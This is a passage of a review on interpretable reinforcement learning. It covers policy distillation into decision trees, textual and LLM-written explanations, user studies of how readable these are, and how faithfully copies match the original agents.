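In all seven Atari games studied, a fixed sequence of moves, played regardless of what was on the screen, did as well as the full machine. Koul and colleagues' Pong machine, by contrast, used the screen and needed no memory. Both results can be right because these versions of the games run the same way every time, so a machine can track how far the game has progressed either from the screen or by counting moves. Neither machine shows how the agent would respond to the ball if the game varied. In versions with an element of chance, the method mostly produced many unconnected states that nobody could read.

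The pruned CartPole machine is easy to understand. It pushes left until the pole starts rotating to the right, then pushes right, much like the rule that Engelhardt and colleagues found in their tree. For LunarLander, Danesh and colleagues could explain some individual decisions but not the machine as a whole. The merged version had only 19 states, but its return was 147 instead of 205, probably because merging preserves behaviour only for recorded combinations of state and observation. New combinations occur in a task with random landings.

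### Answers to questions

Someone who works next to a robot may only need to know when it will take a particular action. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers this kind of question for both hand-written controllers and trained agents. The system describes states with true-or-false predicates, collects the combinations in which the agent took that action, and searches for the shortest logical formula that covers them.

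The states in MountainCar can be described with three predicates, "moving right", "on the left slope" and "fast". An agent that always pushes in its direction of motion pushes right in four of the eight combinations of true and false. Those four differ only in slope and speed, so they can be summarised as "the agent pushes right when it is moving right".

The answer gets worse if the predicates miss a distinction that the agent makes. Suppose "fast" means a velocity above 0.02. At position −0.3, Engelhardt and colleagues' tree pushes left at a velocity of 0.01 but right at 0.018. Both states have the same description, so "moving right, not on the left slope, not fast" is part of the answer for both actions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists such duplicates among the method's faults. If an action occurs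 under every combination of predicate values, the answer contains no condition. Computation also grows exponentially with the number of predicates, and 20 predicates already allow about a million combinations.

Terra and colleagues' own method reports only frequent conditions. It clusters the states in which the agent took an action, then keeps the most common combinations of predicate values in each cluster until they cover a set share of its states. If four combinations occur 700, 220, 50 and 30 times and the share is 90%, the method keeps the first two and drops the other 80 states, which may be noise or emergencies. The text then includes only the predicates that have the same value in every combination kept.

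This method includes a way to measure what the summary loses, which most work on verbal summaries lacks. A program turns the text back into rules and tests them like any other policy. It counts the recorded states that no rule covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action, and checks how often the rules choose the same action as the agent. The researchers used fixed templates to write the text because the three language models they tried left out some of the information.

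A summary can also select states by how much is at stake in them instead of how often they occur. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier method of this kind, HIGHLIGHTS, which uses Q-values to pick important moments from recordings of the agent. VIPER weights critical states in a similar way. In experiments, people preferred these selections to explanations of the full policy, though their confidence did not always match their assessments of the agent.

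### What an action makes possible

The distal explanations in the paper's title came from a study of how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants watched videos of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. A third saw only the videos, a third also received explanations based on states and actions, and a third received causal explanations. Each participant then wrote eight explanations of their own. Apart from the agent's actions and features, they most often mentioned time, especially what the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers.

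The researchers call such a later action the distal action. They construct their explanations from three parts:

- A small decision tree imitates the agent and provides the conditions for each action. It has only as many leaves as there are actions.
- A causal graph shows which quantities each action influences, and how these lead to reward. The researchers drew it by hand.
- A recurrent network predicts which later action the current one will make possible.

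The program keeps only the tree conditions that also lie on the action's causal chain, then adds the goal and the later action. If someone asks why the agent is training soldiers instead of building barracks, the program answers that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that more soldiers will let it attack and destroy enemy units and buildings. A purely causal explanation includes the agent's units and the goal but not the attack.

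Removing conditions in this way makes explanations shorter and more sensible, but the tree still tests the conditions that were removed. This could have hidden the problem with the Pong agent that followed its opponent. A person drawing a causal graph for Pong would probably not include the opponent's paddle as a cause of hitting the ball, so the program would have deleted the test that revealed the shortcut.

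The small tree adds its own errors. It predicted about 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II and CartPole, but only 73% in LunarLander and 68% for a walking robot. Removing the size limit hardly helped.

To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 90 people online. Each person saw three StarCraft II scenarios, one with distal explanations, one with causal explanations and one with none. Which scenario had which type of explanation varied between people. In two scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action in four new videos. In the collaborative scenario, they chose the action they would take to help the agent. The table shows the share of correct answers, with 30 people for each combination of scenario and explanation type.

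| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for causal explanations in the first scenario.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only when people built something together with the agent. The researchers do not settle why. One possible reason is that the collaborative task is a series of building steps, each of which enables another, so an explanation that names the next step nearly gives the answer. This is good evidence that distal explanations help people coordinate with an agent, but weaker evidence that they convey the policy better than causal explanations do.

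### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a rule into fluent prose without templates or a causal graph. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil the agent into a decision tree with DAgger. To explain an action, they give the language model the path through the tree, a description of the task and a few examples.

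They tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. GPT-4, a model from 2023, explained an exploring agent's behaviour in 20 states where both kinds of agent would take the same action, and an expert checked the explanations. When GPT-4 was given the tree path, 18 of the 20 explanations identified the agent's strategy. None did when it was given recorded states and actions instead, or neither. It tended to say the agent was busy rescuing people, a reasonable guess from the task description but wrong for this agent.

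The path helped less with details. Only 7 of the 20 explanations named the agent's specific goal. The path also covers only the current action. When a rescuing agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly in 8 of 20 cases using its own explanation, compared with 13 with no information about the agent's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations came from four sources: the language model given the tree path, the language model given recorded states and actions, a template that put the path into words, and a human expert. The table compares the first source with the alternatives. An odds ratio of 4, for instance, would mean that a person with a 50% success rate under the alternative would have an 80% success rate with the first source.

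| Language model with tree path, compared with | Odds ratio for a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 |
| Language model with recorded states and actions | 14.2 |
| Tree path in template form | 18.1 |
| Human expert | no significant difference |

Judging by the ratios, people predicted worse with the template or the recorded states than with no explanation at all. The template contained the same conditions as the best explanations, so the conditions alone evidently did not help. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to quality. They liked explanations based on recorded states about as much as those based on the tree path, and some admitted in interviews that the recorded-state explanations did not match the agent's strategy.

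Participants also marked the statements they thought were false, but their marks had no significant connection with the actual errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect made-up information, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimated odds ratio is 1.6, with an uncertainty range of about 0.3 to 10, so the data are compatible with anything from no ability to spot errors to a fairly good one.

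*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) measures language models' errors without human judges. A program calculates exact answers to questions about seven small tasks, including a slippery grid and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The questions include which action is best in a state, which of two states is safer, and whether every successful attempt has to pass through a certain state. A reasoning model answered 85% correctly and a medium-sized model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. The program is designed to select hard cases, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

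These questions concern the task and the best way to act in it, not the behaviour of a particular agent. Gross and Spieker consider this knowledge necessary for a faithful explanation, but it is not sufficient, because a language model could answer every question about the best action correctly and still describe an exploring agent as a rescuer. The same kind of calculation can determine exactly where a given policy leads, so future tests could also check what a language model writes about a specific agent.

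## Do people understand the rules they are given?

Most of the researchers who developed these methods call their rules readable, but few have checked this with anyone outside their own team. In most existing tests, people predict the agent's next action with the rules in front of them. One group of researchers took the rules away after people had studied them and measured whether they had become better players. Others have tried to measure readability by computer instead.

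### Tracing a policy by hand

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three CartPole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. The tree was the converted soft tree from the researchers' training experiments. The list was trained in the same way and earned an average return of 414.4 out of 500. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

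Participants rated the tree and the list far higher than the network and finished sooner with them. The published statistics give a rough idea of the size of these effects. The type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings that remains after allowing for differences between participants (F(2, 28) = 19.12). For completion times, the test statistic is 26 out of a possible 30, where 30 would mean that the three policies ranked from fastest to slowest in the same order for all 15 participants. The differences between the tree and the list are too small to matter much.

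To spare participants frustration, the researchers simplified the network in this comparison. They reduced its weights to zeros and ones and removed the activation functions between layers, without which any number of layers amounts to a single weighted sum. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up, so the study probably understates how much easier the tree and the list are to follow than a real network. But it also used an easy task and small trees. The researchers never trained a tree with more than 32 leaves, and Ringer and Tokic found that six leaves are enough for CartPole. Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but not how many answers were right.

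*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, November 2026) did record right and wrong answers. The study distilled a Ms. Pac-Man agent into a decision tree and gave the tree to 50 people, who had to find its action in each of four game states. At the end, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

This tree tests 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen image, none of which has a name or a known meaning. On one path, the agent takes action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost, so even perfect answers would show only that people can read a tree diagram.

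Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". They present the answers, times and ratings only as charts, and they had no second format for comparison. The questions also don't seem to match the printed tree. Each question lists values for features 2, 4 and 12, such as 6909.615, 2007.798 and 15111.683, but the printed tree starts with a test on feature 13, and the thresholds on the path above are all below 21. Participants may have worked with a different version of the tree. The printed tree is also cut off after three levels, while the one that plays the game is larger. Because these points are unresolved, the study adds little to Silva's, although its sample is more than three times as large.

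### Predicting a car from a tree, a program or text

The same policy can appear as a diagram, a program or a paragraph of text. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared these formats by asking 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway.

The car's policy was a tree with seven tests and eight leaves, and people had written it. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, describe how online workers produced 200 such trees by filling in a blank diagram from a fixed list of conditions and actions. The researchers chose one of the largest and gave each participant one of four versions:

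- a tree diagram;
- a paragraph of text, produced with a template;
- a simplified text with plainer sentences and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four express the same policy. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the four questions again with the policy in front of them.

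For the main score, each right answer adds the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, to their total, and each wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the policy minus the total without it, so it can range from −8 to 8. Suppose someone without the policy gets two of the four questions right, always with a confidence of 0.6. Their total is 0. If they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4 with the policy, their new total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and their score is 2 − 0 = 2. The table shows the statistically significant differences between formats.

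| Measure | Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 4 | tree minus simplified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Right answers out of 4 | tree minus basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Right answers, weighted by confidence | tree minus simplified text | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Right answers, weighted by confidence | tree minus basic text | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Score | tree minus simplified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
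| Score | program minus simplified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |

One extra right answer in four is a large effect. But everyone received the policy in the second round, so the study can only compare the formats with each other. It cannot separate the benefit of having a policy from the benefit of practice.

People still rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (by 2.3 standard errors) and the program (by 3.8). They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one participant wrote that it made them "second guess" their first choice. Trust did not differ significantly between formats. Participants whose first video ended with the car crashing had a worse attitude towards the agent than those who saw the same policy reach the finish line, but their predictions were no worse.

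Experience with computers mattered a great deal, but the published figures are hard to interpret. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience in computer science. Tambwekar and colleagues report that people with little experience scored better with the simplified text than with the tree, with an estimate of 2.16 points. That estimate can't be a simple difference in average scores. The inexperienced made up 80% of the sample, so for the tree to be 2.52 points ahead overall, it would have to beat the text by about 21 points among the experienced, and no two scores can differ by more than 16 points.

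Tambwekar and Gombolay write more cautiously that inexperienced participants had better "relative" scores with the text. The numbers are consistent if 2.52 is the tree's advantage for people with experience and 2.16 is how much smaller that advantage is for everyone else. For inexperienced participants, the tree would then be only 0.36 points better than the simplified text, and the program would be no better than the text (1.41 − 1.44). This is a reconstruction, because the full regression isn't printed. If it is correct, the tree's large advantage comes mostly from a few dozen people, and the format made little difference for the other 80%.

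Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should adapt explanations to each user. Zhang and colleagues' study also showed that preference alone is a poor basis for this, because participants liked unhelpful explanations. In a 2024 study that Tambwekar and Gombolay cite, people were less likely to over-rely on an AI assistant when it chose explanations by both preference and performance than when it used preference alone.

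### When learned rules make people play worse

Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard for learned rules, under which people who study them should become measurably better at the task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) applied this standard to a small board game and found that studying learned rules can also make people play worse.

The game is noughts and crosses in disguise. Nine territories lie on three islands, each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was needed because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. The adults in those trials already knew the game, and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

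A program called MIPlain learned the rules by playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. It searches for logical rules instead of estimating Q-values, and the researchers gave it one helpful concept, the pair: two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In words, its rules for the player who starts are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
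- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two moves.

All participants practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was right. One group also received MIPlain's reasons, in text and pictures. Before and after the practice, everyone chose moves in 15 positions without help. The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first results were close to the average, 29 in each group. The table compares the two groups.

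| Position | Clauses in MIPlain's rule | Effect of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | no clear effect |
| Win in two moves | 2 | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | 7 | worse play (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. There were three kinds of position, so a strict correction for multiple tests triples the p-values, to 0.015 for the harm and 0.084 for the benefit. The p-value for the benefit is then above the usual limit of 0.05. A second experiment, with students, had only nine people left to analyse, two of them in the group without reasons, and showed no significant effects.

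Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", a name that recalls Michie's human window. Learned rules help only if people can take them in and if applying them takes less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

For the first condition, the researchers treat learning as a search among all the rule sets a person might consider. If a rule set has n clauses, their number is

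mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of patterns a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number by 32. There are about 1,000 possible rule sets with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated a limit of two clauses for the online group and four for the students. The three-move rule, with its seven clauses, exceeds both.

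For the second condition, they count the symbols a person has to process. A board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single move takes 34. A player who doesn't know about pairs also has to imagine the opponent's replies, each of which takes a similar number. The two-move rule avoids this because the player only has to count pairs after one move. The one-move rule only restates how to win, so it saves no effort, which would explain why it didn't help.

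The account is plausible, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiments they are supposed to explain. They also had only one helpful rule and one harmful rule, both from the same game. A better test would use a new game and fix the limits in advance.

People also had trouble putting the strategies into words. For the two-move positions, only 2 of 37 descriptions from the online group with reasons met the researchers' quality standard, compared with 1 of 33 from the group without. No one in any group described the three-move strategy well, even though the online participants had chosen the right move in about half of the positions they were asked to describe. People can evidently play reasonably well without being able to state the rule, so descriptions and predictions measure different things.

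Seven clauses is far fewer than the hundreds of leaves in many extracted trees. The comparison is not quite fair, because these players had to remember the rules, while an engineer can consult a printed tree. But someone supervising a machine in real time also has to rely on memory.

### Measuring readability without people

Studies like these take time and money, so most researchers report something they can compute, usually the number of leaves or nodes in a tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues object to this because a tree uses only some of its nodes for any one decision. They propose two measures, one for each of Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. The time a computer needs per decision represents the effort of working out one action, and the length of the program in bytes represents the effort of reading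 the whole policy.

These measures are comparable only if all policies use the same kind of code. For example, a software library can compute a network with fast operations on whole tables of numbers, while logic rules run line by line. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python with each multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same values even when one had many more parameters than another.

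The comparison covered about 40,000 policies in 16 tasks, ranging from MountainCar to Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks, all distilled from larger networks. Trees took less time per decision than networks, but a network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

In MountainCar, the two measures can rank a tree and a network in opposite order. A balanced tree with 64 leaves needs six comparisons per decision, while the smallest network in the study needs 14 multiplications and 14 additions. But reading the whole policy means going through 63 tests and 64 actions in the tree, and only 21 numbers in the network.

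When the researchers also considered return, no type of policy was best across all tasks. In LunarLander, a small network offered the best balance of return and readability by either measure, and in Pong a tree did. Simpler policies did not always earn less. In LunarLander, the researchers could simplify the policy up to a point without losing return, and in Pong only fairly simple policies won.

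Kohler and colleagues also looked for properties of a task that predict how readable a good policy for it will be. The number of state features was the strongest predictor by both measures, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for length. The next strongest for length, at 17%, was how far the original network's return exceeded the threshold for solving the task. Relatively simple policies solved Pong (20 features) and the half-cheetah task (17 features), but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features.

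Part of this result follows from how the measures are defined. A linear formula or an ordinary network uses every feature in every decision, so more features mean more arithmetic, while a tree can leave most of them out. Sixteen tasks are also few for such a comparison. The finding does fit the earlier calculation of how many leaves a tree needs for a slanted boundary.

### Do these measures track understanding?

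Kohler and colleagues did not test people. They argue that their measures are sound because the results agree with user studies of ordinary prediction models, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Time per decision agrees with those studies, but length sometimes gives the opposite ranking. To explain this, they cite Lipton's view that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree, which Lipton argued for but did not test. Since they could cite support for either ranking, it is hard to see which result would have counted against the method.

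They also found that networks with better values on their measures take less time to verify formally. This is useful for safety checks, but it relates the measures to computing time rather than to how well people understand the networks.

The highway study is a better test, although it was not designed as one. The tree diagram and the program contained the same seven tests and eight actions. Rewritten as plain code, they would be identical, with the same number of leaves, the same length and the same time per decision. Yet people found the tree much easier to use. The two text versions of the same policy led to fewer right answers than the tree. The computed measures cannot reflect these differences because they apply to the policy, not to how readers see it.

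Measuring readability by size also fails to capture whether names are meaningful. In Kohler and colleagues' code, the car's position is "s[0]" and its velocity is "s[1]". Using "position" and "velocity" instead would make the program longer and therefore less readable by their measure. The Ms. Pac-Man tree, whose features are labeled F1 to F16, would have the same number of leaves if every feature had a meaningful name.

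Time per decision is also likely to underestimate how much harder weighted sums are for people than simple tests are. A processor multiplies 22.592 by 0.02 about as quickly as it checks which number is larger, but most people need pencil and paper for the multiplication.

Another weakness of leaf counts is that they don't reflect the shape of the tree. A balanced tree with eight leaves needs three tests for every decision, while a single chain with eight leaves, like a rule list, needs between one and seven. Leaf counts also don't show whether the tree is divided into meaningful parts, which was decisive in Shapiro's chess endgame.

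Size still matters. In the island game, the seven-clause rule did harm and the two-clause rule probably helped, although the longer rule also required players to think further ahead. A leaf count is a reasonable way to compare two trees of similar shape that use the same features for the same task. It is much weaker evidence when the features differ, or when one policy is a tree and the other a formula. No count can set a general limit on what people understand, because readers differ. Ai and colleagues' estimate for students was twice as high as for online workers, and the benefit of the highway tree seems to have depended on computing experience.

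### Large trees, experts and whole policies

The trees in these tests are much smaller than many that researchers call interpretable. The highway tree had eight leaves and the CartPole tree at most 32, while the unpruned MountainCar tree had 340 and VIPER's perfect Pong tree 385. No one has measured how quickly comprehension falls between these sizes. It may fall slowly for single decisions and quickly for the policy as a whole.

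The participants were mostly online workers and students, and none of the tests involved people who know the task professionally, such as wind farm or rolling mill operators. Experts might do better, because they can supply a reason for a threshold, or worse, because they expect the agent to reason as they do. The Edinburgh chess reports suggest that expertise does not guarantee understanding, but they describe only individual reactions. The effect of experience with a particular policy is also untested. The highway study took 18 minutes on average, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest repeating it over several days to see whether preferences and performance change with practice.

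The largest gap in these studies is that they don't test whether people understand a whole policy. Asking people to trace a tree in five states, or predict what a car will do in four clips, tests whether they can find the next action, but not whether they know what the agent is trying to do, where it will be twenty steps later, or when it will fail. Ai and colleagues came closest to testing this, since their players had to choose moves without the rules in front of them.

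Finding faults is a particularly important use of a readable policy, but these studies did not test it either. Delfosse and colleagues found their Pong agent's shortcut by reading a tree, but they had built the agent and chosen its features. To test whether outsiders could do the same, researchers could give them two trees, one from an agent with the shortcut and one from an agent without it, and ask which agent will lose when the opponent becomes invisible.

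## Does a readable copy tell you about the original agent?

A fault found in an extracted tree may not exist in the original network. How much this matters depends on what the tree is for. If the tree replaces the network, it is the agent, and its differences from the network matter only if they lower the return or cause accidents. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only explains them, as in Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue task, every difference is an error in the explanation.

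### Measuring fidelity

The usual measure of these differences is fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. The result depends on how much each state counts:

fidelity = Σ d(s) × m(s)

Here m(s) is 1 if the two actions match in state s and 0 if they don't, and the weights d(s) add up to 1. Fidelity on visited states sets d(s) to the share of time the agent spends in s, while fidelity on all states gives every state the same weight.

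A copy's fidelity can be much higher when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them than when all states count equally. Suppose a task has 1,000 states, and the agent spends 99% of its time in 100 of them and the rest spread evenly over the other 900. A copy matches the agent in all of the 100 states but in only half of the 900. Weighted by visits, its fidelity is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5%. With all states counted equally, it is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. The lower figure matters when something changes, such as an opponent's behaviour, and the agent ends up in states it rarely saw before.

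Qian and colleagues fit their trees to the states that the agent visits in 1,000 episodes. This keeps the trees close to what the agent normally does, but high fidelity on those states is no evidence that a tree matches the agent in others. High fidelity may also be easy to achieve. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so a tree with a single leaf would have had a fidelity of 100%.

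A fidelity of 99% per step also sounds better than it is. In an episode of 200 steps, the copy and the agent disagree twice on average. If disagreements are independent of each other, the chance of an episode without any is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so 87% of episodes contain at least one. To get through 99% of episodes without a disagreement, the copy would need a fidelity of about 99.995%, or one disagreement in 20,000 steps. In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in difficult situations. In 100 episodes, 99% fidelity means 200 disagreements, and these could all fall into one disastrous episode or be spread thinly over all 100. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

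(Some researchers use the word differently. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fidelity is the drop in an agent's performance when someone removes the features that an explanation marks as critical.)

Fidelity and return are separate measurements, and neither can replace the other. In VIPER's corridor example, a student can agree with its teacher in nine of ten states and still earn no reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found a milder mismatch with continuous actions. They measured the average squared difference between the copy's action and the network's, and the copy with the smaller difference did not always earn a higher return, probably because of drift.

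### A fault that only the copy had

Bastani and colleagues' work on a toy version of Pong shows the risk of treating a copy's faults as the agent's. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. There is no opponent, and the game ends when the ball gets past the paddle. A neural network learned to play perfectly, and VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in 50 test games. But 50 perfect games don't rule out a loss rate of almost 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level), so the researchers tried to prove that the tree never loses.

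They could not check every state, because positions and speeds vary continuously. Instead, they proved a statement that covers all of them:

1. Assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves vertically at a speed between 1 and 2 units per step.
2. Write the movement of the ball and the tree's choice of action as linear equations, each valid in one region of the state space.
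3. Chain these equations together for 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball to come down and return.
4. Ask a solver called Z3 for a starting state from which the ball does not come back up. If none exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, and the same argument applies again from there, so the tree never loses.

Z3 found such a state. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. In this case, Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

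The copying introduced this fault, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the original network would have reported a weakness that the network did not have. The proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network either, and the researchers write in a footnote that they have no way of knowing whether the network fails in other states. The repaired tree is therefore safer to use than the network, at least in this toy game.

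### Students that differ from their teachers

A difference in average return can show that a copy behaves differently from the original agent, even when nobody has compared their individual actions. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, a network trained to play LunarLander scored 149 on average, with a spread of ±34. The tree that imitated it scored 233 ± 58. A perfect copy would have had the same average, so the tree must have acted differently in ways that raised its score, and an engineer who read it would have been studying a much better policy than the network's.

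Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Another possible reason is that the network was trained with PPO and so gives each action a probability. If it chose its actions at random using these probabilities, a tree that always takes the most common action could easily do better. In harder tasks the network did better than the tree. For a two-legged walking robot, the network scored 3,917 and the tree 1,815. Even equal returns would not have proved that a tree and its teacher behave alike, because very different policies can earn the same return.

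Researchers can also measure whether a specific property carries over. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for groups of five to seven simulated drones that search for targets on a grid and send each other messages. They distilled each drone's network into a tree, with a fidelity of 97.9% on states set aside for testing. A program then calculated how likely the trees were to meet 18 requirements, and they met 16, including all five about safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. When the researchers simulated the original networks, the safety results differed from those calculated for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points.

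This is the most direct evidence that a copy's properties can hold for the original, but it is weaker than a proof. Each tree matches its network's choices 97.9% of the time, so the two disagree about four times in a 200-step episode. These disagreements apparently rarely cause collisions. The calculation also relies on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones behave, and Farooq and Iqbal don't present that model as a worst-case bound. The evidence about the networks themselves comes from simulation, which can miss rare accidents. A program can easily check the trees, but they have about 1,800 tests each, which makes them almost impossible for a person to read.

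### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should not rely on such copies when much is at stake. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users who don't know which tenth can trust neither the explanation nor the model. They also have to troubleshoot both the original model and the copy. Rudin and colleagues add that when something looks wrong, it can be hard to tell which of the two is at fault.

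Even a copy with excellent fidelity may reach its answers differently from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, used in the US justice system to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a copy can use race to reproduce the predictions even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues only that the copy could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, not that COMPAS is fair.

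A reader could make the same mistake about the Pong agent that followed its opponent. A tree that tests only the ball could imitate this agent closely in normal play, but anyone relying on the tree would be wrong about what happens when the opponent disappears.

Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can read in the first place, and considers it mostly a myth that such models perform worse. A list of three rules based on age and previous offences predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which can require more than 130 pieces of information.

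The argument is strong where a small readable policy performs as well as a network, as in CartPole and MountainCar, because running that policy avoids every problem of fidelity. It is weaker for walking robots or Sokoban, where nobody has found a readable policy of similar quality. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from one-off predictions with meaningful features, and reinforcement learning often has neither. The claim that we can't know which explanations are wrong is also only partly true here, since anyone can check whether the copy chose the agent's recorded action. But a match doesn't show that the agent chose it for the same reason.

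### Using imperfect rules to find faults

A copy can also serve as a source of suspicions to test on the agent. A wrong suspicion then costs one experiment. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, developed a method called LEGIBLE that does this systematically:

1. Mine rules: The agent plays 600 episodes, and a rule miner looks for short rules about actions the agent takes or avoids. The method keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases. One rule from Pac-Man is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".
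2. Generalise them: A person specifies symmetries of the task. Turning the Pac-Man rule by 90 degrees produces the same rule for east, south and west.
3. Enforce them: The agent plays again, but the rules can overrule it. If the applicable rules recommend exactly one action, the agent has to take it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions that rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.
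4. Compare returns: If the agent does significantly better with the rules than without them, it has a weakness. It acts sensibly in one situation but not in its mirror image.

A rule against going north when there is a wall and no food in that direction revealed a weakness in agents playing two Pac-Man levels. For some other directions, the agents had learned only narrower versions of the rule, with several extra conditions. They did better when the general version overrode their choices.

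Tappler and colleagues compared the mined rules with random rules of similar length and with random interference in the agent's actions. They also combined the most useful rules and measured the return again. The table shows results for two of the six Pac-Man levels and all five driving tasks, each averaged over five agents.

| Task | Mined rule sets that exposed a weakness | Random rule sets | Random interference | Return without rules | With the best rules | After twice the training, without rules |
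|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 0% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 16% | 0% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 2% | 42 | 110 | 69 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 7% | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 9% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 6% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 1% | 361 | 777 | 499 |

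The Pac-Man results are convincing, because random changes hardly ever helped. The driving results are mixed. The significance test lets through up to 5% of useless rules by chance, so the 5% result for the highway task means little. In three of the driving tasks, random rules exposed more weaknesses than rules mined from the agent. The agents there were evidently so poor that many kinds of interference improved them, which could be discovered without describing what they had learned. The mined rules still had the advantage that each success pointed to a particular rule and symmetry.

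This method largely avoids the problem of fidelity because it measures the network's own return, with and without the rules. Any improvement is therefore in the network's performance, even if the rule described the network badly.

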